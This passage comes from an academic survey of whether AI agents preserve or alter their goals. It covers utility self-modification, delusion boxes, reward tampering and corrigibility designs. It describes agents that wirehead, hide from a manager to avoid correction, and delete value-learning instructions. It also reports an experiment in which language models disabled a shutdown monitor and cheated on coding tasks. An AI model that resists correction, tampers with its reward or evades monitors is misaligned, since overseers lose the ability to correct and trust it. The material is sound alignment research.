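A less exotic exception arises when an agent deals with other agents. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with observing that an agent may gain by adding a preference for retaliation to its utility function and letting others see it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a rival courier has a 40 per cent chance of permanently stealing the delivery agent's fourth parcel. If the agent would otherwise be sure of the signature, its expected total is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7.5, or 9. Suppose also that adding a clause about punishing thieves to the goal line would cut the risk to 4 per cent, and that carrying out a punishment would lose the agent another 2.5. The expected total, counted in signatures alone, would then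 be 0.96 × 10 + 0.04 × 5, or 9.8, so the agent should add the clause if it judges by its present goal.

If the theft happens anyway, the agent would cut its losses under the old goal line but seek revenge under the new one. The threat is credible only because the agent really has changed its preferences. Bostrom describes a peaceful counterpart, in which an agent adopts keeping its past promises as a final goal and lets its partners verify this, so that they will trust it with a deal. He adds that others may have preferences about what an agent's goals should be, which can give the agent a reason to change its goals to satisfy or frustrate those preferences.

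Bostrom's notes also describe agents that treat their own choices as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will do. Such an agent might adopt an altruistic goal towards those others, since this would be evidence that they had done the same. Bostrom points out that it could get an equivalent result by always acting as if it had the goal. This wouldn't work for the delivery agent if its rival inspects the notebook, because the rival responds to the goal line itself.

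Omohundro calls such exceptions odd cases, but Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström take the social ones more seriously. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, they suggest that advanced AI systems in highly competitive environments might converge on nearly the same utility function, one that works well for influencing other agents. If they are right, keeping one's original goals would be unusual wherever agents can inspect and bargain with one another. But such an agent would still judge each change by the goals it had at the time. It would change those goals because keeping them intact was no longer the best way to achieve them.

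### A clause that costs more than it is worth

Limited storage can also give an agent a reason to simplify its goals. Suppose the delivery agent's goal line contains a clause about parcels of live bees. The clause makes a difference in one case out of 1,000 and is worth 10 in that case, so its expected worth is 0.01. Using the same space for maps would be worth 0.05. By its present goals, the agent therefore gains 0.04 by deleting the clause. The gain would be zero if the clause made a difference in one case out of 200.

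Strictly, the deletion changes the agent's preferences rather than preserving them. Before the edit, the agent preferred a careful delivery of bees to a careless one, and afterwards it is indifferent. The edit looks harmless because it almost never has a visible effect, but when bees do arrive, the agent loses 10 by its old standard and can't learn of the loss from its notebook.

The answer is less obvious in Omohundro's version, where the agent deletes a part of its utility function that it believes it will never use. If that belief is correct, the deletion changes the agent's preferences over the full set of conceivable outcomes but not over the ones that will occur. In Bostrom's version, there is a real chance that the clause will matter, so an agent that deletes it knowingly accepts a small risk of acting against its present goals. The agent could also save space by replacing the clause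 with a note, such as "for bees, see the file at the depot". If storing the note lowers utility by 0.002 and the note works as well as the full clause, it yields a net 0.008, compared with zero for deletion and a loss of 0.04 for keeping the clause. The agent should then choose the note, which preserves its preferences completely.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, builds the rule of judging by present goals into the design of a machine. The initial software has one part that deals with the environment and another that searches for proofs. It also contains axioms describing the hardware, the software itself, what the designers know about the environment, and the utility function u. The proof searcher looks for a replacement program together with a proof that

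u(switch to the replacement now) > u(leave the present program running).

When Schmidhuber's Gödel machine finds a proof that a replacement program would be better, it runs that program if there is still time. The program may rewrite any part of the software, including the proof searcher and the utility function. Schmidhuber states that the machine can change its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one.

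The delivery agent could therefore never adopt edit A if its axioms were true, because "full marks always" leads to fewer signatures. It could adopt the clause about punishing thieves if its axioms described the rival well enough for a proof. Schmidhuber's machine allows the same kind of exceptions as Omohundro's argument.

The utility on each side of the inequality covers the machine's whole remaining life, including all later self-edits, so the proof has to account for any disastrous edit the next program might make later. The right-hand side also accounts for any better replacement the machine might find later, because leaving the present program running means continuing the search. Schmidhuber uses this to prove that each switch is globally optimal, meaning that making it now has higher utility than waiting for an alternative. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, and it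 holds relative to the utility function and axioms that the machine starts with.

The machine must also ignore any edit that it cannot prove to be an improvement. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine also has limited time and storage. The proof requirement that guarantees against bad edits therefore also makes the machine miss some good ones.

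Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version that replaces ">" with "≥", so that the machine edits itself as soon as it can prove that the change will not make things worse. If edit B, which puts the goal line in another notation, makes things neither better nor worse, the strict machine leaves the line unchanged and the relaxed machine may rewrite it. The relaxed machine could also delete a clause that it had proved it would never need, even if storing the clause did no harm.

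### Hibbard's Proposition 4

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proves a stronger result under stronger assumptions. As in Orseau and Ring's model, the agent's program π chooses both an action a′ and the program π′ that will run next. The value of π after a history h is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′)

where the last term averages over the observations that may follow the action. The agent starts with a program, π\*, that always chooses the action and next program with the highest value. Proposition 4 states that π\* will always choose π\* as the next program, so the agent never edits itself.

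The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at some history another program would be strictly better than π\* after the same action. Both programs then face the same chances of each observation, so the other program must do better after at least one observation. Both have the same utility at that point, so the advantage must come from the next choice of action and program. But π\* makes the best possible choice at every history, so the other program cannot have this advantage.

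Hibbard states three assumptions:

- The discount γ is constant.
- The environment can neither read nor write the agent's program.
- The agent changes its program only for a strict improvement.

With a constant discount, the agent's later choices weigh the future in the same way as its present ones. Without it, an agent that expected to become more impatient could gain by restricting its later choices. The requirement of strict improvement rules out edits that are only as good as making no edit. Edit B is one of these, and an agent that broke ties at random might make it.

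The assumption about the environment excludes much more. If a rival courier can read the notebook, the clause about punishing thieves can bring a strict gain, and the proposition no longer applies. The framework also does not account for the resources used for storage, and its utility function scores histories of actions and observations, not the contents of the agent's program. Omohundro's exceptions all depend on the physical form of the utility function, which Hibbard's setting leaves out.

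The result covers every kind of edit, but Hibbard argues that an agent that never changes its program can still improve its predictions, because it learns from its history, which the framework already provides for. Faster hardware lies outside the framework, and Hibbard accepts that an agent might well want it. The proposition therefore describes an agent that already chooses perfectly and has nothing to gain from becoming a different agent.

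Hibbard's proof shows what follows, in an idealised setting, if an agent judges by its present goals. The proof assumes that the agent does so, and therefore cannot independently support that premise. The value formula uses the same utility function, u, at every step, whatever program is running. If a program has a different utility function built into it, satisfying that function adds nothing to the program's value.

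### Four agents and a delusion box

An agent that keeps its utility function may still not do what its designers intended. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* compares four ideal agents that differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future. Each agent has a *delusion box*, which lets it alter its observations before it receives them.

| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
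|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the reward signal in each observation | yes, to show itself the maximum reward |
| Goal-seeking | observations that satisfy a goal, once, and the sooner the better | yes, to show itself the shortest sequence that satisfies the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | each correct prediction of its next observation | yes, to make its observations easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can | not consistently |

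The reinforcement-learning agent starts out unsure whether the box exists. If p is the probability that it does, using the box is worth at least p per cycle, because the box lets the agent set its reward to 1. Without using the box, the agent can expect at most p·r + (1 − p), where r is the average reward it would earn in a world with a box if it didn't use it. So it will use the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not before. If r is 0.75, the threshold is 0.8. The agent can raise p above the threshold by exploring.

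The agent can use the box without changing its utility function. It values its reward signal before and after, and the box gives it an easier way to raise that signal. It needs to overwrite only the reward, so it can still observe the rest of the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations more thoroughly, so they can no longer see the world. The knowledge-seeking agent can learn nothing from a sequence it programmed itself, so it goes back to the real environment. Ring and Orseau argue for most of these results rather than fully proving them.

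This seems to conflict with Omohundro's claim that AI systems will protect their utility measurements from corruption. He answers that whether a system does so depends on what its utility function refers to. A chess robot that values the number in its register of wins will increase the number, but a robot that values actual wins has no reason to. The same distinction applies to the delivery agent and edit C, the forged signature. The agent values the forgery at 10 if its goal line refers to marks in the log, but at 7.5 if it refers to what people really sign, because it then foresees that a parcel will still be in the van.

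Hibbard works out this answer for agents that must learn what the world is like. The agent first infers a model of its environment and then applies its utility function to the model. In one example, the agent observes a switch that takes a random setting every fourth cycle and otherwise stays the same, and it earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next setting. If it watches the switch, it is always right on three cycles out of four and right half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it fakes its observations, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it leaves its observations alone. Hibbard argues from examples, without a general proof, and notes that the incentive to keep observations accurate disappears in a fully predictable world, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe it.

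### When a reward-seeker only protects its code

Ring and Orseau introduce a *survival agent* for the case where the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. This agent gets utility 1 in every cycle where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They argue that in a special case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like the survival agent.

In the special case, the reward-seeking program can turn into only one other program, a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets its own reward to 0. The agent loses no information about the world by faking its reward. The reward-seeker and the survival agent look equally far ahead, and both know from the start how their environment works. The intact reward-seeker sets its reward to 1 in every cycle, so its reward is 1 in exactly those cycles in which its code is intact. The survival agent scores cycles the same way.

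A delivery agent of this kind would have no reason to risk its notebook in the rain. It gets a reward of 1 for as long as the notebook stays dry, whether it drives to Mill Lane or sits in a locked garage, and the garage keeps the notebook dry for longer. The agent would protect its code, including the line that states its goal, without caring about parcels.

Ring and Orseau expect the result to hold more widely, and think it reasonable to assume that an agent still learning about its environment would behave similarly. But the result depends heavily on the simpleton being the only alternative. Suppose the environment could also replace the agent with a more efficient program that kept the reward at 1. The reward-seeker would accept this, whereas the survival agent would resist because it scores any change to its original code as 0. With a wider choice of programs, a reward-seeker protects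 whatever maintains its reward, which need not be its present code.

The knowledge-seeking agent doesn't reduce to a survival agent, even in a simple case. It must stay intact to keep learning, but staying intact is not enough to bring it new knowledge. For this reason, and because the agent resists the delusion box, Ring and Orseau suggest that it may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

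### The Simpleton Gambit

In a companion paper from 2011, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, Orseau and Ring let the environment read the agent's code but not write it. The agent can still rewrite itself so badly that it can no longer pursue its utility function, which makes it mortal in that sense. The test case is the Simpleton Gambit, an offer that a utility-maximising agent accepts. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes the offer as a larger reward than any other action would bring, on condition that the agent makes itself unable to do anything afterwards except some default action.

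The offer has to be something the agent already values. A high enough reward signal will persuade a reward-seeker, but not a delivery agent that values real signatures. Suppose a neighbour offers to obtain the signature from 12 Mill Lane for certain if the delivery agent replaces all its code with the single instruction "Park". The neighbour can read the notebook, so the agent can't pretend to comply. If the agent delivers the parcel itself, with a one-in-ten chance that nobody will ever sign, it can expect 9.75. Accepting the offer is worth 10, so the agent should accept, judged by its present goal line.

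The agent has not changed its utility function. The goal line is still in the notebook, and the agent used it to judge the offer. But no code now reads that line, so the agent no longer works towards anything. It no longer ranks outcomes at all, so the edit fits the definition of neither a preference change nor a preference preservation. Schmidhuber foresees something similar for the Gödel machine. If an environment gives the most reward for repeating one action as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

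An agent that accepts a false offer loses a lot, because it can no longer respond when things go wrong. If the neighbour is lying, the parcel stays in the van and the total is 7.5. The agent should therefore accept only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that the offer is genuine.

The Gambit works because the agent's own future actions are no longer the best way to achieve its goal. Bostrom argues that an agent has reason to keep a goal because it will act on it later, which a parked agent won't do. If the goal line took up any space that the neighbour could use to get the signature, the delivery agent would have a reason to erase that too before parking.

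## The view that it depends on how the agent scores its future

Omohundro's argument depends on the agent foreseeing how an edit will change its later behavior and judging the result by its current goals. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt and colleagues examine agents that lack one or both of these features. They prove that one kind of agent will want to rewrite its goal, that another will be indifferent to doing so, and that an agent with both features will make only harmless edits.

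### Editing the policy or the utility function

In their model, as in Orseau and Ring's, the agent chooses both its action in the world and some part of itself for the next cycle. In *policy modification*, it picks its next policy, so its choice at time t is a pair (aₜ, πₜ₊₁). The delivery agent modifies its policy if it makes edit D itself, changing the code that looks up addresses. In *utility modification*, the pair is (aₜ, uₜ₊₁), and the next policy is the one that is best according to the new utility function uₜ₊₁. Edits A and B, which rewrite the goal line, are of this type. An agent can stay as it is by picking the policy or utility function it already has.

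An agent that changes its utility function can still bring about any behaviour. The change can produce only policies that are best by some utility function, but every policy is best by the function that gives 1 when the latest action is what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. The agent cannot falsify its records, because policies in this model always receive the true history, so the model does not cover edit C (the forged signature).

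### Three ways to value the future

The standard value formula assumes that the utility function and the policy stay fixed. If either can change, a designer has to decide which utility function scores each later history and which policy the agent expects to be following by then.

Let F stand for the average over futures in which the agent's present policy goes on choosing its actions, whatever edits it makes. Let E stand for the average over futures in which each edit takes effect. Everitt and colleagues then define three value functions, in which h₁, h₂ and h₃ are again the next three histories:

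- **Hedonistic:** F[ uₜ₊₁(h₁) + γ·uₜ₊₂(h₂) + γ²·uₜ₊₃(h₃) + … ]
- **Ignorant:** F[ uₜ(h₁) + γ·uₜ(h₂) + γ²·uₜ(h₃) + … ]
- **Realistic:** E[ uₜ(h₁) + γ·uₜ(h₂) + γ²·uₜ(h₃) + … ]

A hedonistic agent scores each moment by the utility function it will have then, and it scores even the present cycle by the function it has just chosen, uₜ₊₁. An ignorant agent scores everything by its present function, but plans as if its edits had no effect on what it does later. A realistic agent also uses its present function, but predicts how its edits will change what it does later.

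"Ignorant" describes the agent's value function, not necessarily what the agent knows. Agents that assume they act on the world from outside are typically ignorant in this sense. But an agent could know exactly what an edit would do to it and still be ignorant if its value function didn't use that knowledge.

### The delivery agent under each formula

Suppose the delivery agent expects its usual round to score 0.6 an hour by its goal line, and γ is 0.9. It will drive the same route this hour whether it makes edit A ("full marks always"), makes edit B (the same goal in another notation) or leaves the goal line in its notebook alone. After edit A, it would spend most of its time parked and score 0.1 an hour by the original goal line.

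With no edit, every formula gives 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.81 × 0.6 + … = 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Edit A separates them:

- The hedonistic agent scores every hour by the new line, starting with this one: 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 1 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.
- The ignorant agent keeps the old line and assumes that it will carry on with its round: 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.81 × 0.6 + … = 6.
- The realistic agent keeps the old line and foresees that it will be parked: 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.1 + … = 0.6 + 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 1.5.

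Edit B changes neither the scores nor the behaviour, so each agent gets 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 again.

| Agent | No edit | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | 6 |

The hedonistic agent makes edit A. The ignorant agent has no preference among the three options and might choose any of them. The realistic agent rejects A but may make B.

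The tie between B and no edit depends on the scale of the scores. If the new line expressed the same scores as percentages, the hedonistic agent would value edit B at 600 and make it, although it would rank its plans as before. Everitt and colleagues rule this out by allowing only utility functions with values from 0 to 1.

### Theorem 14: hedonistic agents edit themselves

Edit A is based on Everitt and colleagues' chess-playing agent, which is hedonistic. Its designer rewards it for legal moves and wins, expecting it to look for good moves. Once it has instead changed its utility function to always return 1, it has nothing left to achieve, except perhaps to stop anyone from restoring the old function.

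By Theorem 14, no policy has a higher hedonistic value than one that always chooses this constant function. A score of 1 in every cycle gives a total of 1/(1 − γ), and no total can be larger because no single score can exceed 1.

The same result holds even for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts how the edit will change its behaviour, because it will judge that behaviour by the new function. It is less clear how dangerous the edited agent would be. It might care only about surviving to keep receiving its scores, which could make it hard to stop, or it might not mind being shut down. Everitt and colleagues leave open which conditions lead to each outcome.

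### Theorem 15: ignorant agents may edit themselves

Theorem 15 compares two policies that differ only in the edit they make at one point. Their ignorant values are equal because the agent predicts its future as if the original policy kept choosing its actions. Both policies therefore lead to the same predicted actions and observations, and the same utility function scores them.

The danger is that an ignorant agent will modify itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer. Similarly, an ignorant delivery agent that needed a slip of paper for a signature might tear out the page that holds its code, because it expects to deliver parcels just as well without it.

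### Theorem 16: realistic agents make only safe edits

Theorem 16 concerns a realistic agent whose initial policy, π₁, is optimal by its initial utility function, u₁. No matter how the agent later changes its policy, each action it takes is as good by u₁ as the action π₁ would have taken.

The proof goes one cycle at a time. Suppose the present policy acts optimally by u₁, and a candidate for the next cycle would act worse than π₁ after at least one observation. The agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, and the candidate can at best equal π₁ after the others. The candidate's average is therefore strictly lower, so the present policy won't choose it. The next policy must then act optimally too, and the same reasoning applies to the one after it.

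If the chess agent were realistic, it would therefore leave its utility function unchanged, because it would predict that a later self that rated all moves equally would win fewer games.

Theorem 16 improves on Hibbard's Proposition 4, which covered an agent that edits itself only for a strict gain. Under that rule even an ignorant agent would never edit itself, whereas Theorem 16 holds however the agent breaks ties. But Everitt and colleagues admit that it is nearly a tautology that realistic agents do well as measured by u₁, since the realistic value function is expected utility under u₁. Like Hibbard's proof, theirs assumes that the agent judges by its present goal. They conclude that designers have to build in both that standard and the foresight to apply it.

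### What the theorem permits and assumes

A realistic agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, such as putting its goal in another notation or replacing slow code with faster code that makes the same choices. Everitt and colleagues consider this an advantage over a utility function that penalizes self-modification, because it would be hard to design a penalty that didn't also discourage useful edits.

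The theorem covers only behaviour, however, and an agent can change its preferences without changing its behaviour. Suppose the delivery agent works out its best policy and then replaces its goal line with "full marks for each action this policy prescribes, and none for any other". It will make the same trips as before, so Theorem 16 allows the edit. But a signature obtained by departing from the policy would now be worth nothing to it. This change in preferences would matter only if something later made the agent depart from its policy.

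The guarantee also covers only histories the agent actually reaches. If the agent will never choose to drive into the river, it may adopt a policy that would act foolishly once it was in the water. It can't adopt a policy that would act foolishly with a parcel of live bees, because the parcel can arrive without the agent choosing it. In the earlier example, the agent gained by deleting its clause about bees only because it could use the space for something else, and storage space has no value in the model.

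That exclusion is part of a wider assumption called *modification independence*, under which neither the agent's utility functions nor its beliefs about what it will observe may depend on its past edits. The assumption fails if a rival courier reads the notebook, and a realistic agent would then add the clause about punishing thieves.

The agent must also know what each edit does. In the model it always knows this, because it chooses its next policy or utility function explicitly. A realistic agent that mistook edit A for edit B would value A at 6 and might well make it. The theorem also assumes that the agent optimises perfectly and that only the agent makes edits, so it doesn't cover changes caused by rain or technicians.

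### A practical test of judging by present standards

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies the idea to programs that learn from stored experience. Each new experience could change what the program values. When a reward differs clearly from the program's prediction, the program trains two copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without, and predicts how each would behave. It scores both with its current estimate of reward and keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as high as the other.

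Tests of this approach used four grid worlds and three simulated robot-control tasks, each with a way to collect reward without doing the intended job. In one grid world the job is to push a box upwards, but a tile that gives a bonus of 5 leads the program to push the box down. Ordinary learners exploited such loopholes, while the filtered ones performed about as well as programs trained on the intended reward.

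The filter's success depended on foresight as well as the standard of judgement. When the program looked only one training step ahead, the filter was unreliable, because the program's behaviour changed only after its estimate had already begun to favour the loophole. In another grid world, where a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato, the filter worked only when the researchers supplied a model of the world that the bucket could not corrupt. A sound standard of judgement therefore did not protect the program from false observations.

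Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the program's estimate of a policy's value is never wrong by more than ε, accepting an experience leaves the program at most 2ε worse off, by the intended reward, than rejecting it would. The filter therefore depends on a good initial estimate. In the box-pushing world, a filtered program did no better than an ordinary learner if it had no prior loophole-free training, but 300 steps of such training were enough for it to do better. The researchers warn that a poor initial estimate can entrench bad preferences.

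### Resistance to correction and to learning

The same entrenchment is the main drawback of a realistic agent, because it protects a mistaken goal as firmly as a correct one. Suppose the manager sets out to correct an error in the delivery agent's goal line. The agent still scores its future by the faulty line, so it expects 0.6 an hour if it keeps that line and 0.1 an hour once she has replaced it. Driving its round while she makes the change is worth 1.5, as with edit A. Hiding for an hour until she gives up earns nothing during that hour but 0.6 an hour afterward, so it is worth 0.9 × 6, or 5.4. The agent would hide for as long as 13 hours, which is worth 0.9¹³ × 6, or about 1.53.

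Theorem 16 doesn't cover this case, since the manager makes the edit. But the realistic formula implies that the agent will resist correction once other people can write in the notebook, as Everitt and colleagues explicitly say.

They name a related problem for agents that learn their goals. Suppose the manager gives the agent a rough goal line and an instruction to revise it each evening in response to complaints. A realistic agent scores tomorrow by today's goal line, so it scores every revision as a loss and has a reason to delete the instruction. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) explains that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has values, which affect how willing it is to learn new ones and how likely it is to manipulate the process.

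A change in an agent's objective can look like corruption to the agent even when it follows a fixed schedule. The LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* describes an agent that looks a fixed distance ahead, such as ten hours. It now cares about hours 1 to 10, but an hour later it will care about hours 2 to 11. Hour 11 is worthless by its present standard, so it wants to edit itself to look nine hours ahead next time, then eight, and so on.

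An agent with a wrong picture of the world may need to try actions that seem inferior, and designers often build in some random exploration for this purpose. This exploration lowers expected utility by the agent's own estimate, so a realistic agent may also remove it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem for AI systems that serve a person whose preferences change. A system that scores each moment by what the user wants at that moment can score higher by making the user easier to please, much as a hedonistic agent makes itself easier to please. A system that scores everything by the user's initial preferences may hold back changes that the user would have come to value. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which preferences count, and find that each one either encourages unwelcome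 influence or makes the system too cautious to be very useful. Their result suggests that the present utility function shouldn't be assumed to be the right standard, at least for people's preferences.

### Tracing the incentive through a causal diagram

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses diagrams to find the source of this resistance, with arrows showing what influences what. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a chain of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to its reward. A diagram can therefore prove that an incentive is absent, but not that it is present.

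An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent gets its reward from whatever reward function is installed at the time. That creates a short chain:

action now → later reward function → later reward

This is the hedonistic agent's incentive to tamper. It disappears if the agent scores all later states by the reward function it has now, but a longer chain can remain:

action now → later reward function → later action → later state → reward by the present function

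An agent that takes this chain into account has a reason to preserve its reward function, so that its later actions serve its present aims. Everitt and colleagues call this agent *TI-considering*, where TI stands for the time inconsistency that a changing reward function produces. It is the same as the realistic agent. A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if its present reward function will determine all its future actions. Its plan leaves out the effect of the later reward function on later actions, so it has no reason to protect or change the function.

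They compare the designs in a grid world where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A human user corrects the function if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change the rewards itself by stepping on special tiles. The ordinary agent uses the tiles to set both rewards to 1 and collects everything. The TI-considering agent avoids the user and the tiles, and keeps collecting rocks. The TI-ignoring agent neither avoids the user nor steps on the tiles, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds.

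The indifference in Theorem 15, which looked like a defect, makes the agent correctable. It also leaves the agent exposed to accidents, so Everitt and colleagues recommend choosing between the designs based on whether protection from accidents or openness to correction matters more.

The diagrams also break modification independence into conditions. The stored reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and it must score states of the world without referring to later versions of itself. For a TI-considering agent, the function must also carry no information about what will happen next, because otherwise the agent might alter it just to learn something from the user's reaction.

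Another design lets the agent plan for corrections without resisting them. The agent tries to maximize the reward function the user intends, which is fixed but unknown, and treats what the user says as evidence about it. In the grid world, an agent that trusts the user goes to see her as soon as possible. A correction changes the agent's beliefs about its goal but not the goal itself, so the agent doesn't need to protect its goal from correction. But it may ignore a correction it judges uninformative, and that judgement may be wrong if its assumptions about how people express their wishes are mistaken. It might also seek information by unwelcome means, such as interrogating the user.

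### Learning algorithms that ignore interference

A designer's choice of learning algorithm can by itself determine which kind of agent results. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study agents whose chosen actions may differ from the ones carried out, because a supervisor steps in or a motor is damaged.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, values an action by its immediate reward plus the best value available afterwards, assuming the agent will take the best action next. Langlois and Everitt prove that it settles on the policy that would be best if nothing interfered with the agent's actions. It therefore has no incentive to evade a supervisor, but it doesn't learn to avoid damaging itself either. Evolution strategies, which favour the policies that earn the most reward overall, take interference into account and may learn to get round it.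 A third algorithm, Sarsa, ignores interference if its updates use the next action the policy selected. If they use the action that actually took place, the agent may steer towards situations where interference hinders it less.

### Goals that reward accepting a correction

Several researchers have tried to remove the resistance without making the agent ignore its future. They want a *corrigible* agent, which does not resist authorised attempts to change its goal or shut it down. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, adds a safety layer that counteracts a utility maximiser's incentive to resist such changes. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, instead changes the goal itself.

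Hudson gives the agent a way to refuse any correction without loss, so it has no reason to put effort into hiding. The new goal then scores each action by the value it would have under the old goal if the agent refused all corrections, whether or not it actually does. The goal also adds a small bonus for actions that accept corrections. The agent considers only this score, which it receives as soon as it selects an action, before carrying it out.

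With a bonus of 0.1, the delivery agent's options have these values when the manager is on her way with a correction:

| Option | Old goal | Hudson's version |
|---|---|---|
| Drive the round and refuse the correction | 6 | 6 |
| Drive the round and accept the correction | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| Hide for an hour, ready to refuse | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Hide for an hour, ready to accept | 5.4 | 5.5 |

The agent drives its round under either goal, but it refuses under the old one and accepts under the new one. Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that does not refer to the stored goal, and that the agent loses no performance before someone requests a correction. The proof of equal performance assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions and not to its goal. Hudson also proves that the agent has no incentive to tamper with its goal, because it receives the score for an action before the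 action can change anything.

In a test with three language models, Hudson set coding tasks that the models could pass only by cheating, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time under an ordinary goal and 1 per cent of the time when the prompt gave them the transformed goal. The transformation made them accept being stopped but didn't improve what they were trying to do, since they still cheated in about 92 per cent of cases.

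The method doesn't discourage the agent from blocking a correction when doing so has no downside for the agent. If the delivery agent's usual route happened to keep it out of the manager's reach, the new goal would give it no reason to take another. Hudson therefore advises designers to ensure that disrupting the channel for corrections has at least a slight downside for the agent.

Hudson's agent is compatible with the view of Everitt and colleagues. It accepts a new goal because its current goal rewards acceptance, so it is still judging by its current goal.

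## The view that giving up a goal is not irrational

Omohundro and Bostrom held that a rational agent judges an edit by its present goals, whereas Everitt and colleagues treated this as something a designer has to build in. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, July 2025) that an agent can knowingly abandon a goal and still take every means that reason requires of it.

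### Means-rationality and ends-rationality

*Means-rationality* is adopting suitable means to an end, and *ends-rationality* is choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons. Philosophers usually call means-rationality instrumental rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) attributes to anyone insofar as they adopt suitable means to their ends. A delivery agent that took an excellent route to collect useless signatures would be means-rational, whatever we thought of its goal.

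The argument for goal-content integrity has to rely on means-rationality alone. Bostrom pairs it with the thesis that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so he can't assume that an intelligent agent has good reasons for its goal. Ends-rationality wouldn't reliably support the argument anyway, since an agent that examined its goal and found no reason for it might give it up.

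### The timing problem

Suppose Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she considers whether to keep this goal and decides to give it up. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. On Monday she had the goal, but nobody offered her any cake. On Tuesday she turned a cake down, but eating it was no longer her goal. Southan, Ward and Semler generalise from such cases:

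1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has.
2. While the agent still has a goal, it has not yet failed at that goal by abandoning it.
3. By the time the failure comes, the goal is no longer the agent's goal.
4. So the agent never fails to take a required means to a goal it has at the time.

Defenders of this view agree that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it is usually a rational thing to do. They deny only that means-rationality forbids giving it up, and they don't predict that agents will do so. If they are right, the delivery agent reasons correctly about means whether it keeps its goal line or makes edit A ("full marks always").

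In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) identifies a different gap in Bostrom's reasoning: even if something would help an agent achieve its goal, the agent may not pursue it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because fairness and other people's welfare matter too. Similarly, a delivery agent that cared about obeying the manager as well as about signatures might let her rewrite its goal line. Omohundro could accept this, since the agent would still be weighing everything it currently cares about. The timing problem is more radical because it applies even to an agent that cares only about signatures.

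### The delay objection

The obvious reply is that people often have to secure the means to a goal well in advance. If Marian wants to paint a wall tomorrow and throws away her only brush today, she is irrational today, even though she won't fail to paint the wall until tomorrow. Southan, Ward and Semler call this the delay objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to get rid of a means one will need later, but they make an exception when that means is the goal itself. If Marian throws away the brush, she will fail tomorrow at something she still wants to do, whereas if she gives up the goal, she will no longer want to do it.

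One critic tests this exception with a simplified version of a case from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish, but she doesn't press it. The critic argues that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall painted and is refusing a necessary means to it.

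The critic mainly argues that failing to achieve a goal is different from being irrational about it. An agent that sets out for 12 Mill Lane on good information and finds the bridge closed has failed without being irrational. Another agent might plan poorly and forget its pen, but still succeed because the recipient happens to have one. If an agent can succeed without being rational, showing that Marian never fails at a goal she currently has doesn't show that she was rational on the first day.

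The exception also has awkward consequences beyond goal-keeping. A woman might want her children to be provided for after her death but never get round to making a will. When the money fails to reach them, she is dead and has no goals, so she never fails at a goal she has at the time. The exception as stated doesn't cover her case, because a will is not a goal, but the reason behind the exception does. Yet we would ordinarily say that she neglected the means to something she wanted. Southan, Ward and Semler could accept that she broke no rule of means-rationality and criticise her on other grounds. They would then have to say the same of an agent that let someone switch it off, since a switched-off agent has no goals either.

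Philosophers also disagree about the form of the requirement. On a *narrow-scope* reading, if Marian intends to paint the wall, she must intend whatever she believes is necessary for it. On a *wide-scope* reading, the requirement rules out only the combination of intending to paint the wall, believing that this requires pressing the button, and not intending to press it. Marian can escape this combination by immediately giving up her intention to paint the wall. But if she doesn't intend to press the button and waits for the goal to disappear overnight, she violates the requirement for the rest of the day.

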